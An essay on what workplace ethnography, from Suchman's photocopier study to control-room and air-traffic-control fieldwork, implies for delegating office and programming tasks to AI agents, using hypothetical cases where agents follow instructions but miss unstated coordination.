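# What workplace ethnography shows about delegating real tasks to AI agents

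## Workplace ethnography, AI agents and delegation

Workplace ethnography is the study of work through prolonged observation where it happens, often with recordings and interviews. Since the late 1970s, ethnographers have watched people at work in offices, control rooms and hospitals, and have repeatedly found that written procedures succeed because staff do a great deal of coordinating that nobody writes down. Companies now delegate multi-step office and programming tasks to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by using tools, such as a file search or an email program, and reading the results. Agents work from instructions and records, which leave out this coordination, so the finding is directly relevant to delegating work to them.

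In a hypothetical case, an events coordinator asks an AI agent to send the revised delivery schedule to all suppliers by noon. The agent finds the newest version in the shared folder, checks the addresses against the supplier list and sends the emails on time. The revision moves the florist from a morning slot to five in the afternoon, and she pulls out soon after the email goes out. A colleague of the coordinator had meant to phone her first, as he does whenever a small supplier gets bad news. Ordinarily, the coordinator would have seen him on the phone across the desk and waited to send the schedule. The agent followed every instruction, but neither the schedule nor the supplier list mentioned phone calls.

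### How ethnographers study work, and what other methods establish

A researcher would have to be in the office, probably for months, to learn about the phone call. Ethnographers of work sit beside people through ordinary shifts, learn enough of the job to follow it, take notes and ask about things as they come up. Many also record audio or video so they can replay half a minute of work and see who looked up, who stopped talking and what each person did next.

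Single episodes deserve this attention because people are poor at describing their own routines. Suchman (1985) argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* that when people reconstruct what they did, they make it look as if they carried out a plan and leave out the improvising. If an interviewer asked the coordinator how she sends out schedules, she would probably describe checking the file and the addresses.

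Researchers have studied AI agents with several other methods too, and each supports a different kind of claim.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers collect | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged observation | Notes and recordings of work as it happens | How people coordinate in practice, including habits they would not think to mention | How common the pattern is elsewhere; what caused a change |
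| Interviews | People's accounts, usually after the event | What people noticed and how they explain it | What they did without noticing, or have forgotten |
| Surveys | Answers to fixed questions, often from many people | How widespread an opinion or a reported habit is | Why people gave those answers; whether they do what they report |
| Usage logs | Messages, tool calls and file changes stored by software | What people typed and what the agent did, often on a large scale | Whatever happened away from the software |
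| Experiments | Outcomes under conditions that researchers control | Whether a change causes a difference | Whether the result holds in a team with its own history |

Of these methods, experiments provide the strongest evidence about cause and effect. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups of people made forecasts together. For each forecasting question, the researchers randomly chose half of the groups to receive an AI agent that joined the conversation unprompted, and compared them with groups of the same size without one. Random assignment makes it unlikely that prior differences between the groups explain the result. A team's habits are harder to reproduce in a laboratory. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) point out that experiments of this kind often bring strangers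 together for short tasks, and strangers have no shared habits for an agent to disrupt.

Questionnaires and interviews can give different impressions of the same experience. *DocuTeam* (2026) tested a writing tool in which several AI agents start discussions throughout a document. Participants did not rate it as significantly more demanding than a baseline version. In interviews, though, they said they had more agent discussions to monitor but less need to steer them. These changes could plausibly have offset each other, which would explain the lack of a significant increase in the ratings, but interviews cannot show that the two effects were the same size.

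Logs are the most objective record for counting things, but somebody still has to decide what they are evidence of. In *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects*, Çögenli (2026) developed two research papers, one with Claude and one with ChatGPT, from the same record of 843 conversational turns between an app's founder and an AI assistant. Both started from the question of how the project kept its continuity, but the Claude paper came to be about the labour of keeping the collaboration usable, and the ChatGPT paper about the scattered and changing state of the project. With one researcher and two attempts, this is only an illustration, but it is a useful warning about inferring motives and meanings from a transcript.

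Many recent studies of agents carry the label "in situ", which means the agent was in a real workplace but not necessarily that the researchers were. The in-situ findings of Qadri and colleagues, for instance, come from interviews with 17 people.

Critics have questioned how far ethnographic findings generalise, as Martin concedes in *Control Rooms*, a short history of the best-known field studies. He replies that similar arrangements turned up in one control room after another, and that the accumulated studies help a researcher analyse a new setting, though they don't predict what is there. This modest claim is probably right. AI adds a further problem, because fieldwork takes months and a vendor can replace the product in that time. *"Collaborating" with AI* nonetheless argues that ethnography suits the subject, because understanding what it means to work "with" AI requires following its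 design and implementation as well as its use.

### The working vocabulary

Articulation work is the work of fitting tasks, people and timing together so that the main work can proceed. If the person with the figures is on a late train, moving the meeting to the afternoon is articulation work, while presenting the figures is part of the main work. In *The Articulation of Project Work*, which draws partly on hospital fieldwork, the sociologist Strauss (1988) distinguishes explicit articulation work, done by people whose job is to coordinate, from implicit articulation work, such as that of a research project's secretary, whom colleagues regard as invaluable but seldom celebrate. Unstated coordination is a wider term that covers all the norms, cues and adjustments, such as a coordinator's glance across the desk, by which people align their work without writing them down or announcing them.

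Situated action is action worked out in response to particular circumstances, with plans as one resource among others. For example, a cook with a recipe might start with the sauce because somebody else is using the oven. Suchman, who developed the idea in a study of people using a computerised photocopier, compared a plan to a map. A map can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller can also look at the terrain and work out how the two correspond, which nobody can do from the map alone. A plan likewise depends on someone who can see the situation and match the plan to it.

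People pay little attention to work that is going smoothly, which makes it hard to study. A breakdown is a moment when coordination fails and people must stop to work out what is going on, as when two colleagues arrive at a meeting with different agendas and have to ask which is current. Ethnographers value breakdowns because people then put into words what they had taken for granted. Repair is what people do afterward to restore shared understanding or correct the work. In this example, the colleagues compare dates and settle on the later agenda. Suchman treats repair as a normal part of communication, since people are always detecting and fixing small differences in understanding. Frequent repair therefore does not necessarily mean that a workplace is badly run.

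A workaround is a way of getting work done by using a system differently from how it was intended. For example, a clerk types "ring before delivery" into the fax-number box because the form has no other place for it. Strauss similarly describes people "making do" when a minor problem comes up, and perhaps thinking through a proper rearrangement later. Automation also creates such work. Çögenli cites research by Fox and colleagues on "patchwork", their term for the calibration, troubleshooting and repair that frontline staff do on automated systems to close the gap between what the technology is promised to do and what it does.

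These ideas reached software design through computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), a research field that formed in the 1980s as networked computers spread. Schmidt, in *Divided by a common acronym*, traces its practice-oriented branch to the failings of earlier research on computer-mediated communication, which had treated communication as separate from the work. The conferencing systems from that research could manage messages but did not help with the drawings, program code and budgets the messages were about. Sociologists who joined CSCW argued that designers should first find out how people cooperate in the settings they mean to change.

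Martin credits the field studies with several lasting design concepts, but a mixed team at Lancaster University that tried to turn fieldwork on air traffic control into new electronic tools produced prototypes and no deployed system. Schmidt complains that CSCW has since become so fragmented that its findings no longer build on one another.

### Delegation and the agent loop

Delegation means handing a task to a person or agent who chooses some of the steps, while someone else remains answerable for the result. Strauss observes that delegated responsibilities almost always leave some discretion, and that somebody keeps the authority to monitor and correct the work. When the work goes to an AI agent, people use oversight to direct, check, stop and correct it.

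Strauss also reports Leigh Star's research on an artificial intelligence group of the 1980s, in which a researcher would carve out a problem, work on it alone for a while and then "restore" it to the main project. He writes that restoring it could become hard when the articulation work was tacit and there was a lot of discretion. People now use agents in much the same way. They hand over part of a task, leave the agent to do it alone, and then have to fit the result back in.

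*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the simple loop behind OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the surroundings (such as the current folder) and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool call. The harness carries out any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message instead of a tool call and control returns to the user.

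In the florist's case, the agent might have made tool calls to search the folder, open the newest schedule, look at the supplier list and send the emails. In its closing message, it would have correctly reported that the schedule had gone out.

An agent of this kind adjusts its plan as it works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival coding agent, describes three phases that blend together (gathering context, acting and verifying results), with each result informing the next step. To that extent the agent resembles Suchman's traveller, who checks the map against the ground. The agent, however, can check its plan only against what its tools return. It can read the error from a failed test, but in the florist's office it had no way to notice a colleague on the phone.

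Limited memory further restricts what an agent knows about a workplace. Every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can process at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may be lost. A new session starts without the previous conversation, so in practice an agent carries over only what it or somebody else has written down about the workplace. Users write lasting rules in an instruction file that the harness loads each session, and the agent saves its own notes. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first.

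### One user or a whole team

Each agent described so far serves one person and runs with that person's files and permissions, and only that person sees it work. In 2026 vendors began to sell agents that work in a team's shared chat and documents. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier products were "very single-player", whereas Claude Tag, which works in channels of the chat service Slack, is "multiplayer".

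According to Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, the agent in a channel uses accounts that an administrator has set up for it, so everyone there works with the same access, whatever their own permissions. Everyone in the channel can see the result and open a record of each tool call. Anyone can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, even if someone else requested it. The agent can use what it learns in public channels anywhere in the workspace. When someone calls it into an existing thread, it receives at most the first 50 messages, so it may miss the most recent ones in a long discussion.

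The documentation describes the product's design but doesn't show how teams use it. Still, the design changes what delegation involves. A colleague may change a task that someone else gave the agent. The agent may also repeat a tentative remark from one channel as information in another, or act on a decision that the latest messages in a thread reversed. With a single-user agent, one person could in principle catch such problems before they reached anyone else.

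This raises three questions for anyone who hands work to an agent. The first is what unstated coordination people rely on when they work together. The second is what agents disrupt when they work from plans and records, and how much of that better models will fix. A more capable agent might have asked the coordinator whether anybody needed a warning before the emails went out, but no improvement in the model alone would have let it see across the desk. The third is what oversight should look like when the people who must direct and check the agent were already doing the coordinating.

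## Why plans do not determine action

In the early 1980s, support staff at Xerox reported that customers found one of the company's large photocopiers "too complicated". This puzzled the designers, because a photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman, a doctoral student in anthropology who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, spent about 20 hours in offices watching newcomers try to use it. They were visibly confused, and she couldn't tell what was going wrong either. This convinced her that the problem was real and that she would need video to understand it.

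Suchman's study became her thesis, which Xerox issued in 1985, and then a book in 1987. She chose copying tasks that had given people trouble in offices, asked first-time users to do them, and filmed them while leaving them on their own. This was not workplace ethnography in the strict sense. The thesis calls it "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation", and in *Talk with Machines, Redux* (2021) Suchman puts her own "fieldwork" in quotation marks. Her recordings of first-time users can't show how an office would adapt to the machine.

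### How the copier followed a plan

The copier in her study had an "expert help system", a program that guided newcomers through a job on a video display. It began by asking whether the document was bound, whether the copies should be two-sided, and so on. The program used the answers to select a plan, a list of steps the designers had written in advance, and then displayed the instructions one screen at a time. The designers assumed that anyone following the instructions was also following the plan, so they could treat each of the user's actions as a step in it.

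The machine could detect very little of what the user did. Its sensors registered covers opening and closing, paper in the automatic feeder, and selections on the display. It had no microphone, no record of earlier attempts, and no way to detect whether there was a page on the glass. After each change, the program worked backwards from the last step of the plan until it reached a requirement that the machine's current state did not meet. It then displayed the instruction for that step.

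Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs, because two people sharing a job tell each other what they think is going on, and a researcher can listen. She laid out the transcripts in four columns. The first held everything users said and did that the machine could not detect, and the second held the few actions it could. The third showed what the machine displayed or did, and the fourth gave the designers' reason for that response. The middle two columns contained everything available to both the users and the machine. By comparing them with the outer two, she could find the moment when the users' understanding of the job began to differ from the designers' assumptions about it.

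### Copying a journal that was no longer bound

Two of the users wanted two-sided copies of a journal. The machine made two-sided copies with its automatic feeder, which took only loose pages, so the plan had them first copy the journal page by page on the glass to make a loose-page master. They soon found that the journal's pages were larger than standard paper and started again with the reduction setting on. The journal was still on the glass with the cover closed. The program detected the closed cover, so it skipped the instructions for placing the document and went straight to the instruction to press Start, as the users had predicted. It had no record that this was a second attempt, but the closed cover was enough to produce the right instruction.

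They finished the master copy, ran the two-sided copies, and found the pages in the wrong order. The machine had no means of detecting this, so they decided to run the job again. They left the job description alone, since they still wanted two-sided copies of the same journal. But in the designers' scheme, that description meant starting from a bound document, and the display told them to lift the feeder to get at the glass. They waited for the machine to move on "after it realizes that we've done all that". Suchman's columns show what happened next:

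| What the users said and did | What the machine registered | What it displayed | The design's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited for about eight seconds, then wondered whether to change the job description | Nothing | The instruction to lift the feeder | The job starts from a bound document, and the feeder is down |
| Looked at the description and decided against changing it | "Change", then "Proceed" | The description, then the same instruction | The job is the same as before |
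| Lifted the feeder so that the machine might "think we're done" | Feeder up | Instructions for placing the document on the glass | This is the next unmet requirement |
| Put it down again | Feeder down | The instruction to lift the feeder | The earlier requirement is unmet again |
| Agreed that the document was "not anymore" bound | "No" to the question about binding | The altered description | This is a new job, starting from loose pages |

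The users' trick with the feeder nearly worked. Suchman notes that the program would have moved on as they wanted if they had also opened and closed the small cover over the glass.

The users' overall aim stayed the same during this episode, and their original description of it was still accurate, but their immediate task was now to feed in a stack of loose pages. Suchman's explanation is that any statement of intent sits inside larger purposes and contains smaller ones, so it can stay true while the next step changes. A colleague standing beside them would have seen the loose pages and heard them talking.

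### The false alarm and the garden path

The users interpreted the display much as they would have interpreted a person. They took a new instruction as confirmation that they had done the last step correctly, and a long silence as a sign that they had left something out. When an instruction reappeared, they concluded that they should repeat or correct the step. These habits usually worked. But the program could also return to an earlier instruction because the user had accidentally undone a step, which has no counterpart in ordinary conversation. Several pairs closed the whole feeder when instructed to close the small cover beneath it. The display went back to the instruction for lifting the feeder, and at least one pair mistook this for the next step and ended up repeating the same steps in a loop.

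Suchman describes two kinds of trouble that the machine could not detect. In one, the false alarm, users see an error where there is none. One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document, and the machine delivered a single sheet, the first page of the master copy. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them objected. They stopped and studied the display for a remedy, but it showed only the next step, because nothing was wrong. An opening screen had explained the need for a master copy, but they had evidently not understood it. Later they finished the master and waited eleven seconds for the machine to produce the other four copies. They then guessed that they had to go through the whole procedure five times.

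In a garden path, users make a real error and the machine's response hides it from them. Another pair wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. The display showed an instruction to put all the originals in the feeder, but they put in only the first page, probably because older copiers took one page at a time. The sensor registered paper, and the machine made four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. The display now showed that the copies had been made, which fitted both her understanding and the designers'. She replaced the first page with the second. The display then showed an instruction to remove the originals, which she thought she had just done. The program could not continue until the feeder was empty, but the users were waiting for it to copy page two.

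Two people talking face to face would have cleared up either misunderstanding in seconds. Suchman acknowledges that the designers could have added a check for a single page. But such a check catches only one mistake that someone has foreseen, and Suchman knew what the users meant to do only because she could hear them.

### What Suchman claims about plans

Suchman argues that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan orients people towards a result beforehand and helps them account for their actions afterwards, but it does not specify what they do in between. She was arguing against a view then common in cognitive science and AI, that a plan comes before any purposeful action and prescribes it at any level of detail.

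Suchman illustrates this with a shopping list, an example she takes from the philosopher John Searle. The list specifies what to bring home, but not which aisle to try first or how to choose between two brands of butter. A longer list could cover some of this, but it would be useless in a shop with a different layout. Suchman considers vagueness a strength in a plan, because whoever writes it cannot know the circumstances of its use.

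The preface to Suchman's thesis contrasts a European navigator, who charts a course and keeps to it, with a navigator from Truk in the Pacific, who sets out with only an objective and steers by the wind, waves and stars. Suchman argues that all action is like the Trukese navigator's, "however planned or unplanned". Even with a chart, the European has to steer through the waves that actually come. Some readers have taken her to mean that people do not plan, a reading the preface partly encourages. A profile of her, Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, more accurately presents both action and planning as situated. People draw up plans at a particular time and place, with whatever they have to hand.

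### The case for planners

The best-known defence of planning is Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993). They argued that people and intelligent machines are both physical symbol systems, which turn what they sense into symbols, store and manipulate those symbols, and turn some of them into movements. They also argued that such systems can respond to their surroundings, and that researchers who thought otherwise were criticising a distorted version of the theory.

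They object to an example in Suchman's 1987 book, in which a canoeist plans a route through rapids but "effectively" abandons the plan once the current takes hold. They reply that experienced canoeists would think it foolish to enter rapids without expecting to keep to the planned route, and that stunt performers often say nearly all of their work is planning. They think Suchman's idea of a plan is too narrow, because most plans are strategies that make each action depend on current information, and a good plan for running rapids includes ways of recovering from mistakes. They acknowledge in a footnote that she gives the plan some role in setting the initial conditions, so the disagreement is about what guides the canoeist after that.

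Vera and Simon's clearest demonstration uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One kind of program first moves everything above the largest disk to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the other disks on top of it. The first and last steps are smaller versions of the same puzzle, so the program breaks them down in the same way, keeping a list of unfinished goals in memory. It never checks the pegs, so it cannot recover if somebody shifts a disk.

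A second program keeps no such list. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the target peg and moves it if the rules allow. If another disk is in the way, moving that one becomes the goal, and so on until it finds a legal move. After each move, it checks the pegs again, so if somebody interferes with the puzzle, it carries on from the new position. The program consists entirely of symbols and rules, yet it responds to the situation at every move.

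They also describe working systems that combined planning with quick reactions. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove itself along a half-mile suburban course with three intersections. In one version, a neural network trained on a human's driving followed the road, and a planner with a map took over when the vehicle had to decide where to turn. Phoenix simulated firefighting in Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers reflexively moved away from encroaching flames, and a planner revised their orders when it received their new positions.

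These examples settle part of the dispute by showing that symbolic planners can respond to changing circumstances. They do much less to rebut the photocopier study, because the copier's help system already worked rather like the second Tower of Hanoi program. It checked the current state after every change and found the next step, instead of following a fixed script. That is enough for the puzzle, because everything relevant is on the pegs and the goal never changes. At the copier, the relevant facts were a stack of loose pages on the table and a conversation between two people, and checking the sensors more often would not have revealed either.

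### Replies, and plans as communication

Vera and Simon had shown Suchman drafts, and her five-page *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993) appeared in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*. Her thesis had already answered their main charge. In it, she accepts that designers have to give a machine a description of the situation because they cannot give it the situation itself. She objects when they treat the description as the situation itself and so never ask how well the two correspond.

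In another reply, a paper also titled *Situated action*, Clancey (1993) argued that the symbols in a program are descriptions that a human interpreter has written down and stored, and that they need not resemble anything in the brain. If he is right, a program that solves a problem with symbols does not show that people solve it the same way. This matters a lot for theories of the mind, but not much for deciding whether a machine can help someone with a job. *Situated cognition*, a philosophical paper on the dispute, concludes that Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an interpretation of those claims that may contain a revolutionary insight.

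The most useful idea for understanding today's agents came from the AI researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman. They had built Pengi, a program that played an arcade game by reacting to what was on the screen. Vera and Simon discuss Pengi as one of the main attempts to put situated action into practice. *What Are Plans For?* (1990), by Agre and Chapman, distinguishes two views of plans. The first treats a plan as a program, so the thinking happens when somebody writes it and carrying it out is mechanical. The second treats a plan as communication, like directions from a friend. "Turn left after the bridge" is useful only to someone who can recognise the bridge and decide whether a footbridge counts.

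On the communication view, somebody has to interpret a plan on the spot. This is why a plan can leave the action open, as Suchman insists, even if it consists entirely of symbols, as Vera and Simon insist. The practical question is how much of the situation the interpreter can perceive.

### What still applies to AI agents

Much of Suchman's critique doesn't apply to today's agents. The copier could skip steps in a plan but not write one. A language-model agent writes its own steps and revises them as results arrive. It can also ask questions and use what the user has already told it in the session. If the two users with the journal had been able to tell the copier that they already had a loose copy, that would probably have solved their problem.

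An agent's plan is very close to what Agre and Chapman meant by plans as communication. When an agent writes a to-do list, the list goes back into the prompt, and the model can reorder it or drop an item that no longer makes sense. To this extent, Vera and Simon were right that planning and responsiveness could go together.

Limited access to the setting is harder to overcome. If Suchman's four columns were used to describe an agent's work, the messages and tool calls would fill the middle two, and everything people said and did away from the software would go in the first. An agent can read far more than the copier could sense, but it still has no access to what is in that first column.

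The garden path shows why this matters even when an agent checks its work. If an office manager asks an agent to renew all the software licences that expire this month, the agent might find a list in the finance folder, renew every licence due, confirm each renewal, and report that it has finished. But the design team keeps its own list on a whiteboard. The manager meant every licence in the company, and the agent took "all" to mean every licence on the list it found, just as "all of your originals" came to mean one sheet in the feeder. The report makes sense on either reading, so neither has reason to look further. A more capable agent might ask whether other teams keep their own lists, which would help if the manager knew about the whiteboard.

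The copier's designers also assumed that a description of the job was enough context to interpret whatever users did next. An agent likewise starts with a request and judges its results against it, while the people who made the request keep talking, change their minds and finish parts of the job themselves. Their request may still be accurate, like the description of the journal, but no longer indicate what to do next. This risk is greater on long projects, where a written goal can become outdated. An agent can handle such a change well if somebody mentions it, but people often don't mention what seems obvious to everyone in the room.

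Users' misunderstandings may have changed less than the machines have. The copier's users overestimated a machine with only a bare display, and one pair supposed that it could tell whether they had placed the document correctly on the glass. Agents write fluent replies, which could encourage the same mistake. *Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026), a study of video recordings of people using ChatGPT, found that participants sometimes treated it as a human-like conversation partner and sometimes as a document that would stay where it was. The word "agent" may add to the confusion. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is a status people ascribe in social interaction, not a property that can be found in a model. They warn that companies have an incentive to promote the label because it can shift blame from the developer to the software.

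### A blind user, a volunteer and a voice agent

There is still little direct evidence on these points. Suchman's current research concerns AI and the military, according to Stanford HAI's *Generative Frictions*. The closest successors to her copier study come from ethnomethodology, which examines the everyday methods people use to make sense of their own and others' actions, often by analysing video frame by frame. In *AI in situated action*, Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of AI in this tradition and found that they focus mainly on how interactions open and close, miscommunication, and non-verbal behaviour. A long office task that an agent carries out mostly out of sight is a different subject.

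Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues (2026), in *(Computer) Vision in Action*, filmed a blind woman, whom they call Laura, using a voice agent that received video from her phone to look for a stain on a blanket. Moments later, she looked again with the help of an experienced sighted volunteer, who also saw the blanket through a phone. The volunteer and the agent had much the same access to the scene, which makes this a more demanding test of the agent than the copier study was of the help system.

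The agent could describe what the camera showed when Laura spoke to it, but unlike the volunteer, it still could not act on its own when something came into view. Rudaz and colleagues conclude that voice agents will lack a key resource of human helpers until they can do this. To help its users, the copier would therefore have needed both a camera and the ability to respond to the loose pages on the table without waiting for somebody to press a button.

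This evidence comes from two short episodes with one participant, selected from four hours of video, and the researchers describe their findings as local. Laura also worked with the agent first, so she may have used something she learned there in the second search. The limitation is specific to the product she used, and vendors could remove it. Some agents already contribute to conversations unprompted, including the one in the forecasting experiment.

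Removing it would raise the question of how far an agent should decide what matters in someone else's task, which the copier's designers never had to face. A helper makes such a decision whenever they mention one thing and let another pass, and Rudaz and colleagues doubt whether voice agents should take over the full range of these decisions from people. An agent that commented on everything its camera showed would be too disruptive to work with. A useful agent would have to recognise which changes mattered to the person it was helping, and when that person could be interrupted.

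## How control-room staff coordinate by watching and overhearing

People who work side by side in a control room continually judge what a colleague needs to know and whether now is a good time to mention it. *Team work* (Heath and Luff, 2000) describes railway control rooms, power stations and similar settings as having clearly allocated tasks and detailed formal procedures. Ethnographers found that staff in these rooms still relied heavily on watching and overhearing one another. Less regulated workplaces probably need unstated coordination at least as much, although colleagues in separate buildings have to manage it by other means.

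### The Bakerloo line

The same two sociologists, Heath and Luff, did the best-known of these studies, which examined how staff ran trains on the London Underground. They observed and interviewed staff and made audio and video recordings of them at work. They reported the study in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (1991) and developed it in a journal article, *Collaboration and control* (1992).

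The study focuses on the control room for the Bakerloo line. A controller manages the trains, and a divisional information assistant uses the public address system to tell passengers what is happening. They sit side by side, each with screens that include closed-circuit pictures of the platforms. Both face the fixed line diagram, a display with lights that show where the trains are. Everyone works from a paper timetable, and the controller's main job is to manage the gaps between trains so that the service keeps to the timetable.

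This example is a composite of what the researchers describe, not one of their transcripts. A gap opens behind a southbound train. The controller calls its driver and asks for a two-minute wait at the next platform to even out the spacing. The assistant, who is checking the platforms on a screen, overhears the controller's half of the call and looks up at the line diagram to see how far back the following train is. Soon after the call ends, the assistant tells passengers further up the line that their train is a few minutes away. The controller has not mentioned the gap to the assistant or asked for an announcement.

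### Listening while doing something else

Heath and Luff call this monitoring "surreptitious". According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, the controller and assistant overhear each other's calls, infer what is going on and make their own calls accordingly, while leaving each other plenty of room to work. So they don't have to stop and brief each other.

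An advantage of overhearing over sending messages is that the speaker doesn't have to work out who needs the information. Listeners work that out for themselves, and they usually know more about their own jobs than the speaker does. The controller, for example, doesn't need to know which platforms are crowded or what the assistant announced five minutes ago.

Heath and Luff argue that staff can make sense of each other's cues only if they also know the "natural history of the day", their term for the run of problems and adjustments since the shift began. For example, a half-heard call about a spare driver might make sense at once to someone who knows that a train broke down an hour ago, but not to someone who has just walked in, even if both can see the same line diagram.

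These studies predate AI agents, so any conclusions about agents are inferences. Suppose an agent took over the controller's adjustments, texting drivers and silently entering each change in a database. The assistant would no longer hear changes being made, and would have to keep checking the database or wait for an alert. The designers of the alerts would have to decide in advance which changes mattered to whom, whereas overhearing also covers cases nobody has foreseen. The agent would also miss most of the day's history, because people had only spoken it aloud.

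Overhearing doesn't require a shared room, so software could restore some of it. NASA's space shuttle mission control staff used voice loops, audio channels that let them follow other people's relevant conversations while doing their own work. An agent that announced its changes on such a channel would be much easier to work alongside than a silent one, as long as it didn't talk too much.

### Thinking aloud, and catching someone's eye

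Control-room staff also help their colleagues monitor them. Martin notes that the controller words conversations with drivers so that the announcer can also follow them, stresses certain actions, and looks pointedly at the line diagram.

During serious disruption, the controller reworks the timetable and marks temporary changes on the paper copy. Everyone in the room needs to know about these changes, because staff working from different versions could make the disruption worse. The controller mutters the numbers to himself as he works. AcaWiki describes this as a way of making his reasoning for the changes available to colleagues, who can then tell that they will have to adapt.

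The muttering is probably useful largely because it comes before the decision is final. The assistant can start thinking about what to tell passengers, or point out a problem while it is still easy to fix. A database normally shows a change only after somebody has saved it, so if an agent rewrote the timetable, its colleagues would get an accurate timetable but no warning of the change. The agent could display its reasoning as it worked, but people would have to look away from the trains to read it, whereas they can listen to muttering while they watch.

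Staff also watch for each other's mistakes, but tend to correct them indirectly, because an outright correction would intrude on a colleague's role. In one episode, the controller was on the phone and had not reacted to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly between the line diagram and a monitor, trying to draw the controller's attention to the problem without interrupting the call.

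A glance is a good way to raise a small doubt, because if the controller already knows about the problem, the assistant has lost nothing and embarrassed nobody. With an agent, the assistant would have to put the doubt into a message, and people may not bother unless they are fairly sure something is wrong. It would also be harder to tell that the agent needed help. The assistant could see that the controller was busy on the phone and looking elsewhere. An agent's log might show which records it had opened, but somebody would have to read the log and notice that one was missing.

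Heath and Luff warned designers that giving everyone in the control room an individual display would also remove these cues, because a colleague's glance at the line diagram would no longer point to anything they could both see. Since more and more people relied on the timetable, they did propose an electronic version that the controller could mark with an electronic pen. Changes would then reach everybody immediately, including people outside the room who could not overhear them. Heath and Luff thought an algorithm might later predict the effects of a change.

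### Paper strips in British air traffic control

Air traffic control staff used slips of paper for much of the same coordination. Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, sociologists at Lancaster University, studied British controllers at work in the early 1990s, and worked with Bentley and other computer scientists on how to use the findings in design. Two controllers, two assistants and a sector chief sat together at each console, which was called a suite.

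Before an aircraft entered a suite's airspace, a computer printed a flight progress strip. The strip listed the airline, flight number, radio code, destination, planned path and flight level, which is the aircraft's altitude in hundreds of feet. Staff put the strips in a rack they could all see and amended them by hand as the situation changed.

According to *Artifact as an Audit Trail*, a summary of the Lancaster fieldwork, anyone at the suite could amend a strip, and each person used a different coloured pen. They crossed out the old detail but left it legible, so a colleague could see what had changed, what it had changed from, and who had changed it. If a flight looked likely to cause trouble, they would "cock out" its strip, pushing it partly out of its slot so it stuck out from the others.

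The rack as a whole also showed which aircraft were about to enter the airspace and which were already inside it, because their strips sat in different parts. Staff removed a strip when its aircraft left. *Multiple Representations of Information* quotes the researchers as saying that "the orderliness of the strips stands proxy for the orderliness of the skies". Staff used the strips mainly for planning, while the radar showed what was happening at that moment. If the plan had two aircraft passing 2,000 feet apart, the radar showed whether they were going to.

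Several people consulted the rack for their own work, so any of them could notice a mistake. A colleague planning the next ten minutes might see a flight level that clashed with another strip, tell from the ink who had written it, and ask them about it. Nobody had to set aside time for checking, although a busy group could still overlook a visible error.

A database would keep a better audit trail than coloured ink, because it can store the time and author of every change and nobody can mislay it. If one member of the suite worked silently through a database, the others could still reconstruct what that person had done, but they would be less likely to notice it in passing, because the change would no longer be on the rack they were already using. The rack also helped people who did not suspect an error, whereas a log is most useful to someone who already does.

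### Four months with a Paris team

Mackay's *Is Paper Safer?* gives the most detailed account of what controllers did with strips. The French national research centre for air traffic control sponsored the project, originally to find out how to help controllers move from paper to "more modern" computer systems. Mackay and a colleague followed one team, 9-West, at the Athis Mons centre near Orly airport for four months, including nights and weekends. They spent the first six weeks only observing. By the end, they had almost 50 hours of video and detailed notes on more than 100 hours of work.

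Two or three people usually worked together at a position. The radar controller talked to pilots and handled up to 20 aircraft, while the planning controller organised incoming traffic and negotiated with neighbouring sectors. Mackay found that a good deal depended on how controllers handled the paper strips. The engineers designing replacements told her that strips mattered because of the information printed on them. They thought choosing an item from a menu with a mouse served the same function as writing on paper.

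The placement of a strip could show how urgent it was. The planning controller had to make the radar controller aware of approaching problems without distracting him. She could see what he was writing and hear him talking to pilots, and she knew roughly what was in his field of view. If a new strip didn't concern him yet, she kept it in her own area. If he would need to deal with it soon, she moved it to the edge of his vision. She put an urgent strip on top of his board or, rarely, among his own strips. If it couldn't wait, she leaned into his space. He could reach for a strip early, or leave even an urgent one until he was ready to take it in.

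Software can label notifications by the urgency of the problem, but the planning controller also judged the state of the person receiving them. An agent that added flights to a shared database could rank them by risk quite accurately and still interrupt the radar controller during a difficult exchange with a pilot. It might do better if it could listen to the radio, so the problem comes partly from the agent's limited access to the room and partly from how it delivers its messages.

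Moving strips also settled who was responsible for each aircraft. When traffic grew heavy, the team split a group of sectors between two positions, and a controller took on an aircraft by picking up its strip. Colleagues could see who had taken the aircraft and that this person knew about it. If an agent could reassign flights in a database, the record would list the new owner but would not by itself show that this person knew. The prototypes that Mackay discusses kept responsibilities clear by reducing the overlap between the controllers' roles, which risked weakening their checks on each other. With paper, two people could write on different strips on the same board at the same time, each aware of the other's note and ready to check it at the next opportunity.

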